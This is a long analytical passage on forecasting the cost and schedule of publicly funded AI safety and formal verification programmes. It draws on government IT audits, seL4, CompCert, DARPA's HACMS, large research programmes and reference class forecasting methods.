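Senior officials' lack of technical knowledge is probably a problem for AI safety programmes too. Trendall (2021), in *NAO report finds ‘consistent underperformance’ of government digital programmes over 25 years*, reports that auditors often traced failures to non-technical leaders who made decisions too quickly and gave digital specialists too little support. ARIA's programme directors are technical experts, so this should be a smaller problem there than in an ordinary government department.

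The other causes of overruns in government IT mostly do not apply to AI safety engineering. NS&I has to move the accounts of some 25 million customers to a new banking system without losing any data. GAO found that weak planning for new financial systems at DHS increased the risk of data errors and delays. A new proof checker has no old database to convert, does not have to serve every hospital in England on the same day, and does not leave anyone paying for an old version if it is late. One defence accounting system had a reported delay of 48 months and $333 million in extra costs, largely because more organisations were going to use it. The makers of a safety toolkit would welcome more users.

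The audits can't support a specific reduction in the uplift for safety tools relative to other government IT, because they list causes without measuring how much each one added to the cost. Without data migration, NS&I's programme might have avoided most of its delay or very little of it. Unlike most of these programmes, safety tools also carry the risk that nobody knows how to build them.

Better records may eventually help. According to GAO, DHS has required major programmes since May 2025 to record the type and root cause of any baseline change made after a certain stage. But in October 2025 the department decided to dissolve the office that had introduced the rule. Officials said in May 2026 that at least part of the office was back.

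### Why famous failures cannot supply a base rate

People know about the Virtual Case File and HealthCare.gov because they went wrong. A collection of such cases can illustrate how projects fail, but it leaves out the projects that went well, so it can't be used to estimate how often projects fail.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Take 1,000 projects and assume that 10.6 per cent of them double in cost, as in the 2022 dataset. Suppose that 80 per cent of those projects become famous, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The fame rates are invented, but the direction is surely right. The number of famous projects is then

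$$106 \times 0.8 + 894 \times 0.02 \approx 85 + 18 = 103$$

and 85 of the 103, or 83 per cent, doubled in cost. Someone who learned about IT from the news would think that doubling was normal, when it happened to about one project in nine.

Famous cases are just as unreliable for finding causes. Many accounts of failed programmes mention unclear requirements, but these may be nearly as common in programmes that succeeded. An auditor would have to examine both groups in the same way to find out. Studying only successes creates the opposite problem. In 2011 Congress's auditors asked federal departments which IT investments had best met their goals, and studied seven of them. Their study produced a helpful list of good habits, such as involving users early, but no success rate.

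Cancelled projects can also distort cost records. In 1996 the British government signed a contract worth about £1 billion to pay welfare benefits with plastic cards at post offices. It abandoned the project in 1999 with the software unfinished. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that the last forecast was for a three-year delay and a 30 per cent budget overrun. A database that used this forecast would record a fairly ordinary cost ratio of 1.3.

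A base rate has to come from a list drawn up before the projects' outcomes were known. The British portfolio comes close, as does the one in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Major Digital Projects Report 2026* (2026), which covers 103 Australian government projects at 43 agencies and finds most of them on track. Both mainly publish confidence in current plans, so a forecaster would still have to find each project's original business case and follow the project to its end. The DHS list already includes original baselines, but GAO left out nine of the department's 36 major programmes, partly because some were low-risk and already in use, so successes are the most likely to be missing even from this list.

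## Records of research and formal verification programmes

Government IT projects mostly build things that somebody has built before, but an AI safety toolkit is partly research, so its builders may find that the plan can't work. The closest records come from formal verification projects and large public research programmes, few of which failed by overspending or finishing late. Seven of the best known all spent their budgets and ended roughly on schedule, but two missed their main technical goal, and only one changed how its whole field works.

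"Delivery" can therefore mean at least three things: the programme finishes the work its funder paid for, it reaches the technical goal that justified the work, or people outside the programme adopt the result. An overrun ratio normally covers only the first.

### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, built it between 2005 and 2009 and proved that its code does what its specification requires. Zhang, Klein and colleagues, in *Simulation Modeling of a Large-Scale Formal Verification Process*, put its size at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler.

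The team's kernel developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation, and a program translated it into a precise design in the proof software. The proof specialists wrote a more abstract specification of what each operation should achieve, and proved that the design met it. The developers then wrote the fast C version by hand, and the specialists proved that it matched the design. If either proof exposed an error, the whole team might have to return to an earlier stage.

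Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. The proof about the C code reused invariants from the proof about the design, and starting it too early could have lost the benefit of that reuse. Doubling the staff to run both proofs at once would therefore not necessarily have halved the schedule.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, the proof took 11, and research on the proof tools took another nine. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years. It thinks it could do the same job again in fewer than 10, but this is an inside-view estimate, and nobody has repeated the project. The 25 person-year figure is the better guide for a new toolkit, because its builders will also have to make their own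 tools.

The group compares this cost with an industry rule of thumb that certifying high-security software by traditional means costs $1,000 per line. At that rate, certification would have cost about $8.7 million, so the proof was cheaper if a person-year cost less than roughly $350,000. The comparison with ordinary software is less favourable. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude, puts the cost at two to three times that of low-assurance code. Fisher and colleagues' figures imply 6.5 times, since 13 person-years went into a kernel that took two to write. The lower multiple presumably allows for the testing and repairs that unverified software needs later.

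CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine instructions it produces preserve the meaning of the source program. Xavier Leroy built it at INRIA, the French computing institute. The code and proof together ran to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. It handled the subset of C that the aviation industry uses, but did not support concurrency or compiling files separately.

Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took so much less work than seL4. A compiler's correctness is easy to state, because the output must behave like the input, while a microkernel's correctness needs a long specification. A compiler also works in separate passes, so Leroy could prove more than ten of them correct one at a time, but the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. A safety toolkit looks more like seL4 on the first point and is probably even harder to specify, since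 people still disagree about what "safe" should mean for many AI systems.

The next table adds five smaller projects that Fisher and colleagues list. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (microkernel) | about 209,000 | 13 | 16,000 |
| CompCert (compiler) | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
| CertiKOS (hypervisor) | 20,500 | 1 | 20,500 |
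| Quark (web browser) | 5,500 | 0.5 | 11,000 |
| Nucleus (garbage collector) | 6,000 | 0.75 | 8,000 |
| RockSalt (browser sandbox) | 10,100 | under 2 | over 5,000 |
| FSCQ (file system) | 24,000 | under 5 | over 4,800 |

The seL4 row uses about 200,000 lines for the original proof. Fisher and colleagues give 480,000, which probably includes later proofs that the 13 person-years do not cover. Using the larger count would raise the estimated proof effort per line of C from about 23 lines of proof to about 55.

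Even with consistent counts, lines of proof per line of code are a poor guide to effort. CertiKOS needed about nine and RockSalt needed 100, yet RockSalt took less than two person-years because it had only 100 lines of code. By Leroy's own count, 76 per cent of CompCert's lines were proof and 14 per cent defined the compiler, a ratio of 5.4, but he wrote the compiler in a much more compact language than C. *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) warns against comparisons of this kind, and criticises a peer-reviewed table that seemed to show a three- or fourfold gain in efficiency since seL4. (People wrote nearly all of these proofs by hand, before AI models could do much of the work.)

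A more basic problem for reference class forecasting is that these accounts record what the projects took but not what anyone expected them to take at the start, so overrun ratios can't be calculated from them. Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct the history of seL4 from logs, meeting notes, version records and team leaders' memories. As late as 2024, *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* described proof development as relying heavily on intuition and expertise. It proposes a way to estimate the work without data from similar projects, which is sensible when such data are scarce, but it tests the method on only one kernel.

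### HACMS

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, is probably the completed programme most similar to a government AI safety toolkit. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether formal verification could stop hackers from taking over vehicles. Infosecurity Magazine's *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security* reported that the programme initially promised public tools, combined in one software workbench, for both commercial and military developers.

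DARPA divided the work into three 18-month phases. It hired professional hackers, the "red team", to attack the vehicles before the work began and again after each phase. The red team had the source code and six weeks for each attempt, but was not allowed to attack the vehicles physically, and everyone assumed the hardware worked correctly.

- **Before the programme:** The red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took control of a small quadcopter in flight by cutting off the real operator.
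- **Phase 1:** Researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software, with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The red team could not break in. The new version had almost all of the old one's functions, but only about 80 per cent of its satellite navigation between waypoints.
- **Phase 2:** The researchers moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. They used seL4 to separate the critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera. DARPA gave the red team full control of the Linux side, and it still could not reach the flight controls.
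- **Phase 3:** The researchers added protection against a malicious mechanic and a camera supplied with malware already installed. They also studied how to use the tools in other military systems.

The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned. If those flights were planned for the end of the programme, they took place in month 36 instead of month 54, a schedule ratio of about 0.67. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a later test in which the red team attacked the helicopter with two test pilots on board and again failed to get out of the camera's partition. Fisher managed the programme and Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA, so their account is not independent. But an attack by a red team with the source code is a much stricter test than a form filled in by a project manager.

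The cost is harder to score. The figures in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2014), the 2015 and 2017 editions and an earlier budget book add up to about $106 million for 2012 to 2017, from that budget line alone. These books contain only yearly requests, with no total from the date of approval. For 2015 and 2016 DARPA requested $63.5 million and HACMS received about $44.5 million, 30 per cent less. DARPA may have cut the work to fit the money, so the difference is not necessarily a saving.

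In some years DARPA reported less than it had planned. For 2013 it planned to verify the full functional correctness of a core operating system, and it later reported verifying "portions" of one. For 2016 it planned to demonstrate at least six security properties and to build much of the software for a quadcopter, a helicopter, an unmanned ground vehicle and an American car. Its report on that year gives no number of properties, and mentions a helicopter and a military transport vehicle but no car. The researchers may have done all the planned work even though DARPA's reports don't list all of it.

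The approach also changed for the better. DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), the original call for proposals, asked for a "clean-slate" method that would generate much of the code from formal specifications. By Phase 2, the most valuable result was a way to protect existing systems without rewriting everything, which is what most of their owners need.

How much of this reached routine use is uncertain. The tools are public, and DARPA reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted them, without giving numbers. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Phase 3's studies covered ground robots, ship controls, networked weapons and satellites. All of them produced a report, but only some included a working demonstration. In 2017 DARPA requested $17 million for the first year of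 a successor, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, to build on the technology. A follow-on programme from the same funder is weaker evidence of adoption than a customer would be.

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs of correctness and that suppliers would then use the same skills on pacemakers and insulin pumps. Eight years later, this had not happened on a large scale. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people in industry and universities, describes industrial adoption of verification as limited. In *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (2025), Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, a tool designed to make proofs easier for ordinary programmers. They report that such tools are still little used because applying them takes so much effort.

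### Four large public programmes

**The Human Genome Project.** In 1990 the US government and its partners set out to sequence human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. They announced completion in April 2003, after 12 and a half years, at a US cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices. That gives a schedule ratio of 0.83 and a cost ratio of 0.9. Biologists now use the result every day, but it left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. Other researchers filled the gaps in 2022.

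**The Exascale Computing Project.** The US Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion over seven years from 2016 on software and research for computers that could do a quintillion calculations a second. Its laboratories bought the machines separately. The project finished its work on time, and national laboratories use the software. Frontier, the first American machine to reach that speed, did so in May 2022, about a year after the target set when the project was starting. But around 2010 the department and its laboratories had been aiming for 2018. Measured from 2010, reaching the goal took 12 years instead of eight, a ratio of 1.5. The later target already included most of that delay.

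In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and translate between languages. One target was a speed of 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, and the project's largest machines roughly reached the bottom of that range. They did not converse or translate as planned. By 1992 the government had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free. Few companies wanted it, partly because ordinary computers had become much faster.

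**DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative.** DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on machine intelligence for three military uses: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for naval commanders. The vehicle could follow roads at low speed, but DARPA ended that work in the late 1980s without achieving the reliable cross-country driving it had wanted. The agency moved money from AI to parallel computing, which had better results. None of the three planned systems entered service in the form DARPA had described, though military planners used related scheduling software in the 1991 Gulf War.

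The main difference between these four programmes is whether a small version of the result already worked when the funder approved them. Their budgets and schedules differed little. Biologists had been reading short stretches of DNA since the 1970s and needed to do it far more cheaply. Engineers already had computers a thousandth as fast as the exascale target, and their main worry was the cost of electricity. In 1982, by contrast, no computer could hold an open-ended conversation. Building one required a new idea, which the Fifth Generation programme could not get by buying more hardware.

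HACMS, like the genome and exascale projects, built on earlier work. According to Fisher and colleagues, the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. Neither seL4 nor CompCert had such a head start, since nobody had proved a practical kernel or a realistic C compiler correct at that scale before. Both teams succeeded, but an unsolved problem is still a serious risk.

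This test is better than asking whether a programme had a "known technical route", because any route looks known once somebody has taken it. It has to be applied carefully to programmes with several parts. When Safeguarded AI was approved, for example, proof checkers existed but there was no usable definition of safety for a whole power grid.

### Schedules of 116 defence programmes

*Delusions of Success*, by Voth, Moseley and Hawpe, compares planned and actual dates for 116 major US defence programmes that started between 1962 and 2012. It measures the time from the formal start of development, or in some cases production, to the date when the first military users could operate the system. About three in four programmes were late, and the average schedule overrun was 37.6 per cent.

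| Type of programme | Number | Mean planned months | Mean actual months | Ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, computing and intelligence | 29 | 68.3 | 84.5 | 1.24 |
| Missiles | 23 | 69.4 | 92.1 | 1.33 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 26 | 66.6 | 77.1 | 1.16 |
| Ships | 17 | 78.8 | 94.7 | 1.20 |
| Helicopters | 14 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 1.26 |
| Vehicles | 7 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 1.21 |

Command, computing and intelligence systems are the most similar to safety software, and they overran by about as much as the other programmes. Across all 116 programmes, the mean planned duration was 69 months and the mean actual duration was 85, an increase of 23 per cent. The average of the programmes' individual percentage overruns is higher, at 37.6 per cent, because it weights every programme equally and programmes with short plans tended to slip by a larger percentage. The higher figure is therefore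 the better guide for a forecaster with a three- or four-year plan.

Voth and colleagues also list 18 missile programmes individually, so percentiles can be calculated. The median schedule overrun was about 24 per cent and the P80 about 65 per cent, close to the 20 and 61 per cent for rail. Missile and railway engineering have almost nothing in common, so the match is decent support for Kahneman and Tversky's idea that percentage errors carry over between fields, at least for schedules.

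As an illustration, Voth and colleagues used the 18 missiles to forecast how long a later one, the SM-6, would take. Its planners expected 76 months. A curve fitted to the earlier programmes gave 95 months at P50 and 124 at P80, and the SM-6 took 115. The test was fair in that the forecast used only missiles already in service when the SM-6 began, but Voth and colleagues knew the result when they chose the example.

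They found no sign that planning had improved in 50 years. They also dismissed a slight upward trend in overruns because the starting year explained only 3 per cent of the variation, below their threshold of 60 per cent. That threshold is unsuitable for detecting a trend, because a real trend can explain little of the variation. A standard test on their figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.065, so overruns may have grown a little and almost certainly did not shrink much.

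The sample probably understates the risk for research. It includes only programmes that reached operation, so it leaves out every cancellation. Most of the programmes also set their baseline after a separate stage for maturing the technology, where a DARPA or ARIA programme does most of its work. And the first usable version of a weapon may lack functions in the original plan.

### Results on all three measures

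| Programme | Finished the funded work | Reached the technical goal | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Yes, in 2009 | Yes | Specialised systems |
| CompCert | Yes | Yes, for most of C | On commercial sale; specialised uses |
| HACMS | Yes | Yes, against remote attackers | Some, mostly unquantified |
| Human Genome Project | Yes, two years early | Yes, for about 92% of the genome | Throughout biology |
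| Exascale Computing Project | Yes | Yes, a year after the 2021 target | Supercomputing centres |
| Fifth Generation | Yes, in 1992 | Speed roughly; language and reasoning no | Very little |
| Strategic Computing | Money spent, some parts dropped | No | Spin-offs only |

The data on the 116 defence programmes are not enough to fill in such a row. Reaching operation implies that the military accepted the system, but the data do not record how well it worked or how widely it was used.

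The seven programmes are far from a random sample. Fisher and colleagues chose seL4 and CompCert as examples because they had worked, and Andronick, Jeffery and colleagues call the seL4 project "a rare success" in *Large-scale formal verification in practice*. Teams that abandon a proof seldom publish a paper about it. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing, on the other hand, are famous partly because they disappointed people. Selection therefore biases the sample in both directions, so five technical successes out of seven cannot be treated as a base rate of 71 per cent.

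The pattern in the successes is also less solid than it looks. All three programmes that began with a small working version reached their goal, as did two of the four that began without one. If the five successes had been distributed at random among the seven programmes, there would have been a 29 per cent chance of all three in the first group succeeding. Three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30 per cent. The case for asking whether a programme began with a working version rests more on common sense than on these counts.

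A set this small can still disprove general claims. The Fifth Generation project closed on time without delivering what it promised, and seL4 succeeded although it was built around an unsolved problem. HACMS is the most useful case for a safety funder, because it got nearly everything right (working examples at the start, hostile testing, early flights) and was still not widely used. A forecast that covered only the technical goal would have missed this lack of adoption.

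## Choosing a reference class and testing its accuracy

A government-funded verification toolkit is an IT project, a public programme, a piece of research and a formal verification project. Each description leads to different records and a different forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and nobody has a general solution to it. The choice of class can more than double the forecast. For a project with an estimated cost of £10 million, the P80 cost would be about £14 million based on the finished IT projects in the 2022 study, £16 million based on the class of 355 rail projects, and £30 million based on a class built for nuclear waste stores.

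Researchers can test the method on finished projects, which is called back-testing. In most back-tests, reference class forecasts are more accurate than the planners' own estimates, but the tests are small and mainly cover construction and energy.

### Similarity and sample size

A narrow class contains projects more like the new one, but fewer of them. In a class of 30, the 24th-lowest ratio is the estimate of P80, but by chance alone it could be anywhere from about the true P60 to the true P90. With 355 projects, that range shrinks to about P76 to P84. But a large class can give a precise answer about projects that don't resemble the new one.

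Cantarelli and colleagues, who reviewed 61 studies of reference class forecasting, describe two attempts to measure this trade-off. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam studied 52 projects and found that matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate, but less reliable as the classes shrank. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes on one building project, from construction in general down to the finishing of offices. Reference class forecasting beat two conventional techniques only when the class was similar enough to the project.

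Forecasters have a lot of freedom in choosing a reference class, and they can bias it without meaning to. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer recommend listing a large pool of projects first and then selecting from it by stated criteria, because people who pick cases one at a time tend to choose too few or too favourable ones. The criteria should use only facts known at approval, such as size, type of funder and technology. Forecasters should set them before looking at the overruns, because otherwise they can find a plausible reason to exclude the projects with bad ones.

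### Weights and priors

A forecaster doesn't have to treat each project as simply in or out of the class. In similarity-based forecasting, which Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed in 2012, experts judge how closely each past project resembles the new one, and the closest get the most weight. Here is an invented class of five:

| Overrun ratio | Similarity weight | Cumulative share, equal weights | Cumulative share, similarity weights |
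|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.6 | 3 | 80% | 70% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The P50 is the first ratio at which the cumulative share reaches half. It is 1.2 with equal weights and 1.6 with similarity weights, because the projects most like the new one went badly. Weighting also makes the sample effectively smaller. A standard measure of the effective size is

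$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{10^2}{24} \approx 4.2$$

so these five projects carry about as much information as four equally weighted ones. The loss is much greater when a few projects get nearly all the weight.

In an experiment, Lovallo and colleagues found that similarity weighting produced better forecasts than regression. A newer version by Zani and Adey takes its weights from data instead of expert judgement, but Cantarelli and colleagues warn that few people have tested it.

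The other approach is Bayesian. The forecaster treats a large, loosely similar class as a prior, meaning a starting belief, and updates it with a small, closely similar one. Suppose the large class puts the chance of a doubling in cost at *p*<sub>0</sub>, and that *d* of the *n* projects in the small class doubled. The updated chance is

$$p = \frac{m\,p_0 + d}{m + n}$$

where *m* is the number of closely similar projects that the large class is worth. The 2022 IT study gives a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 10.6 per cent. If three of ten verification projects had doubled (an invented figure) and *m* were 20, the updated chance would be (2.12 + 3) ÷ 30, or 17 per cent. It would be 12 per cent if *m* were 100 and 24 per cent if *m* were 5.

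It would be a mistake to set *m* to 4,677 because the IT study had that many projects. The ten verification projects would then have almost no effect, however different they were. The right value depends on how much doubling rates vary between types of project. If their standard deviation is *τ*, then

$$m = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{\tau^2} - 1$$

and a *τ* of seven percentage points gives an *m* of about 18. Thousands of loosely similar projects can therefore be worth fewer than 20 close ones.

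Bordley found in simulated decisions that combining a reference class with a model of the project in this Bayesian way gave smaller errors than using either alone. This shows that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. Choosing weights or priors still requires judgement, but it expresses that judgement as numbers that other people can see and change.

### Whether AI safety is too new to compare

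People who build AI safety tools may object that no reference class applies because nothing like their tools has existed before, but managers of ordinary projects say the same. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate from one to ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, cost overrun was about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the scale (95 per cent confidence interval: one to nine). The fitted line implies that a project rated one would finish about 6 per cent under its estimate and a project rated ten about 38 per cent over.

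The team also reports that projects rated ten had a 37 per cent risk of an overrun of 76 per cent or more, compared with 1 per cent for projects rated one. The coefficients in the paper give about 30 per cent rather than 37, so there may be an error, but the difference between the two ratings is large either way.

The team then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated seven or higher by comparing them with 6,219 other projects. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the team found a similar project for all 59, in the same organisation or the same industry. One project rated ten was the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. The company already ran the package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

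The study is good evidence that a feeling of uniqueness is unreliable, but weaker evidence that the feeling causes overruns. *The Uniqueness Trap* describes the feeling as the cause from a statistical perspective, but according to the 2024 paper, its analysis can't rule out that overruns cause the feeling. Managers rated their projects after finishing them, and a manager whose project had gone far over budget had a good reason to remember it as unusual. Ratings were also higher where the design had many unknowns and the requirements kept changing, so they may partly measure difficulty.

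It is doubtful whether the finding about precedents transfers to research. Only six of the 219 projects were in the public sector. Of the 23 rated nine or ten, 18 replaced complex old systems, which many organisations have done before. Precedents for those projects are little evidence that anyone has written a usable definition of safety for a power grid. The test was also lenient because a single similar project counted as a precedent, which is enough to show that a project isn't unique but not enough to estimate a P80. The team also found no link between perceived uniqueness and delay in the 108 projects with schedule data.

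Graham Winch, whom Cantarelli and colleagues quote, argues that "megaprojects are indeed relatively unique", though their promoters sometimes make them more so than necessary. He notes that Britain's Building Cost Information Service has supplied comparisons for six decades, but that these are rigorous only for projects that are not very unusual. He wants a measure of how unique each project is. He seems right, which is also a reason to choose classes by complexity and novelty as well as by industry. Flyvbjerg also conceded in 2006 that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, but added that most projects are new only to the people doing them.

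Novelty is a poor argument for a smaller uplift. A project is riskier than average if its managers ignore other people's experience because they think it is unique, or if its design has real unknowns. When a team calls its safety toolkit unprecedented, its funder therefore has a reason to widen the forecast range and probably to raise the estimate.

In 2004, a Swedish civil servant had to work out how much to charge the nuclear industry for dismantling its power plants, which no country had yet done as a planned programme. Flyvbjerg at first said he had no relevant data. But the official had noticed that his consultants put the cost risk below that of ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense for a job that would take decades and had hardly any precedents. He proposed using cost overruns on transport projects as a minimum and raising the estimate as evidence came in, and this became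 national policy. A funder of safety tools could use overruns on ordinary software projects in the same way, provided there is good reason to think the new work is harder.

Another option is to divide the programme into parts. A proof checker, a user interface and a programming language all have precedents, even if the whole toolkit has none. But forecasts of the parts can leave out the work of fitting them together, which caused much of the trouble at NS&I, so that work needs its own reference class.

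### A class built for nuclear waste stores

Deep nuclear waste stores have nearly as few precedents as AI safety programmes. In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018) set out to forecast the cost of Switzerland's planned stores. They looked at 77 storage projects around the world but had usable cost data for only 22. They therefore tested whether the risks were similar for nuclear power plants, which share the technology and regulation, and for underground mines, which share the digging.

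| Candidate class | Projects with cost data | Median cost overrun | Median schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level waste stores | 11 | 40% | 41% |
| Low- and intermediate-level waste stores | 11 | 73% | 40% |
| Nuclear power plants | 194 | 68% | 40% |
| Underground mines (over 100 metres) | 11 | 33% | 50% |
| Deep underground mines (over 300 metres) | 20 | 0% | 50% |

The team used a statistical test that compares the ranks of the overruns. Cost overruns did not differ significantly between the stores and the power plants, so the team pooled them. The mines as a group had significantly lower cost overruns than the pooled nuclear projects, so the team left the mines out. Schedule overruns did not differ significantly, but the team still excluded the mines to keep the cost and schedule classes consistent.

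The final class had 216 projects for cost and 200 for schedule. The cost uplift was 67 per cent at P50 and 202 per cent at P80, and the schedule uplifts were 40 and 104 per cent. For the Swiss stores, the cost uplifts raised the base cost of 8.2 billion francs to about 14 billion at P50 and 25 billion at P80. The operators had allowed 23 per cent for risk, which would have covered the cost overrun on only 28 per cent of the projects in the class.

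This is a reasonable procedure, and the team published enough detail for others to check it. However, its result depends on the class more than the report suggests. Nine in ten of the projects are power plants, so the uplifts mostly reflect power plants. The test also can't establish that the stores belong with the power plants, because samples of 11 can reveal only very large differences. Neither type of store differed significantly on the same test from the shallower underground mines, whose median overrun was 33 per cent. Both types did differ significantly from the deep mines, so the case for leaving out the deep mines is stronger.

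The baseline is another problem. The team measured the class from each project's final decision to build, but the Swiss estimate dates from 2016 and the decision was not due until 2031. Estimates usually rise before approval, as the Dutch transport projects showed, so the uplifts may be too low for an estimate made that early. (The group that commissioned the study had already called for a 100 per cent surcharge, which is a further reason to check the choices.)

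A forecaster for a safety programme could follow the same steps, but should remember that a non-significant difference between classes makes pooling worth considering without proving that the classes are similar. Publishing the forecast from each plausible class would also help. The choice of class hardly matters if the forecasts are similar, but if they differ as much as those for mines and power plants, the final forecast should include that difference in its uncertainty.

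### How accurate the forecasts have been

As late as 2010, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, wrote that there was little empirical evidence on the accuracy of the method. There is more now. Cantarelli and colleagues found substantial support for it overall, along with inconsistent results. Their review is fairly balanced: Cantarelli co-signed Flyvbjerg's 2018 reply to his critics, and her co-author Jeffrey Pinto has written with those critics. These are some of the tests it describes:

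| Projects | Result |
|---|---|
| 420 public buildings in Turkey | More accurate than other methods before detailed design; regression and a neural-network method were better afterwards |
| Hangzhou Bay Bridge, using 30 long Chinese bridges | Closer to the final cost than the original estimate |
| Public housing | P50 forecasts closer to the actual cost than the contract sums |
| Australian roads | A hybrid beat a fixed contingency but lost to a detailed risk estimate, which had a small sample |
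| Nine US nuclear plants being dismantled | Mixed; better at high levels of certainty, sometimes worse at moderate ones |
| 110 transport projects in Iceland | No clear reason to switch, because existing estimates were already good |
| A multi-billion-kroner Danish public project | No improvement |

The Turkish result makes sense because planners know little about their own project early on, so results from other projects are the best information they have. Once they have a detailed design, reference class forecasting leaves out useful information by ignoring it. Safety programmes are usually still at the early stage when they are approved, which is when the method works best.

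The Icelandic case is less of a failure than it looks, because a reference class of Icelandic projects would have had small overruns, and the resulting small uplifts would have done little harm. The Danish case is more worrying. Themsen followed one project over time and concluded that a correction can't remove bias when politics shapes the estimate being corrected.

Most of these tests check only whether the forecast was closer to the final cost than the original estimate was. This is a weak test in a field where most projects overrun, because almost any increase to the estimate will pass, even an arbitrary one. A stricter test is whether about 80 per cent of projects stay within their P80 forecasts, but this takes far more data than most studies have. For example, if the true rate were only 60 per cent, a standard test with 20 projects would detect the shortfall only about 58 per cent of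 the time.

Comparing the two rail classes gives a rough check of this kind. The P80 uplift from the first class was still about right in the later, larger one, but the P50 uplift was about double the later figure. No similar check exists for research programmes. None of the back-tests that Cantarelli and colleagues describe covers a research programme, and a 2017 review by Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma found no statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness outside engineering projects.

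Ove Arup's 2004 forecast for the Edinburgh tram, £400 million at P80, can't be scored directly because it covered only Line 2, and the city later dropped one of its two planned lines and cut the other short. The 2007 business case allows a fairer test. It put the cost at £498 million, including about £49 million for risk, according to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias*. Applying the 2004 rail uplifts to the full £498 million gives £697 million at P50, £782 million at P80 and £837 million at P90.

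The final cost depends on what is counted. The Independent's *Edinburgh tram scheme had ‘litany of avoidable failures’, inquiry finds* (2023) gives an earlier figure of £776 million, just under the P80 forecast. The inquiry's figure of £835.7 million is almost exactly the P90 forecast, but it includes borrowing costs, compensation and outstanding claims, which the rail class may not. Both figures are in cash prices, so inflation makes the overrun look larger than the 52 per cent measured in constant prices. All three figures understate the overrun because they ignore the planned track that was not built. The tram was therefore a bad result but well within the range of the rail class.

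The planners' own forecast did much worse. They had listed the risks, guessed the probability and cost of each, and run a computer simulation to combine them. In February 2008 this gave a risk allowance of £28 million for a one in five chance of an overrun (P80) and £31 million for a one in ten chance (P90), a difference of only £3 million. In the rail class, the same reduction in risk costs 11 per cent of the estimate, or about £55 million.

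The simulation went wrong because its inputs were based on the assumption that the designs and the moving of underground pipes and cables would be largely complete before the main contract began, although it was clear by autumn 2007 that the designs would not be. Moving the pipes and cables alone went about £50 million over budget, against an allowance of £11.5 million. The most useful lesson for other funders is that a competent risk register can still produce a range that is far too narrow, since the inquiry did not criticise how the team had run the analysis at that stage.

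### The dispute over bias and error

Researchers disagree about why estimates are too low. In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's work "fake news". *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports Love's view that Flyvbjerg had "fooled many people" into blaming delusion and deception. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied that they had never seen such language in an academic journal.

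Flyvbjerg and those who agree with him make two main arguments that estimates are biased, which Budzier and colleagues apply to nuclear projects. The first is that honest errors should fall on both sides of the estimate, but 96 per cent of the nuclear projects went over. The second is that planners should learn from honest errors, but overruns have not shrunk in decades. On this view, changes of scope and poor ground conditions are the visible causes of an overrun, and the root cause is that planners underestimated how likely they were.

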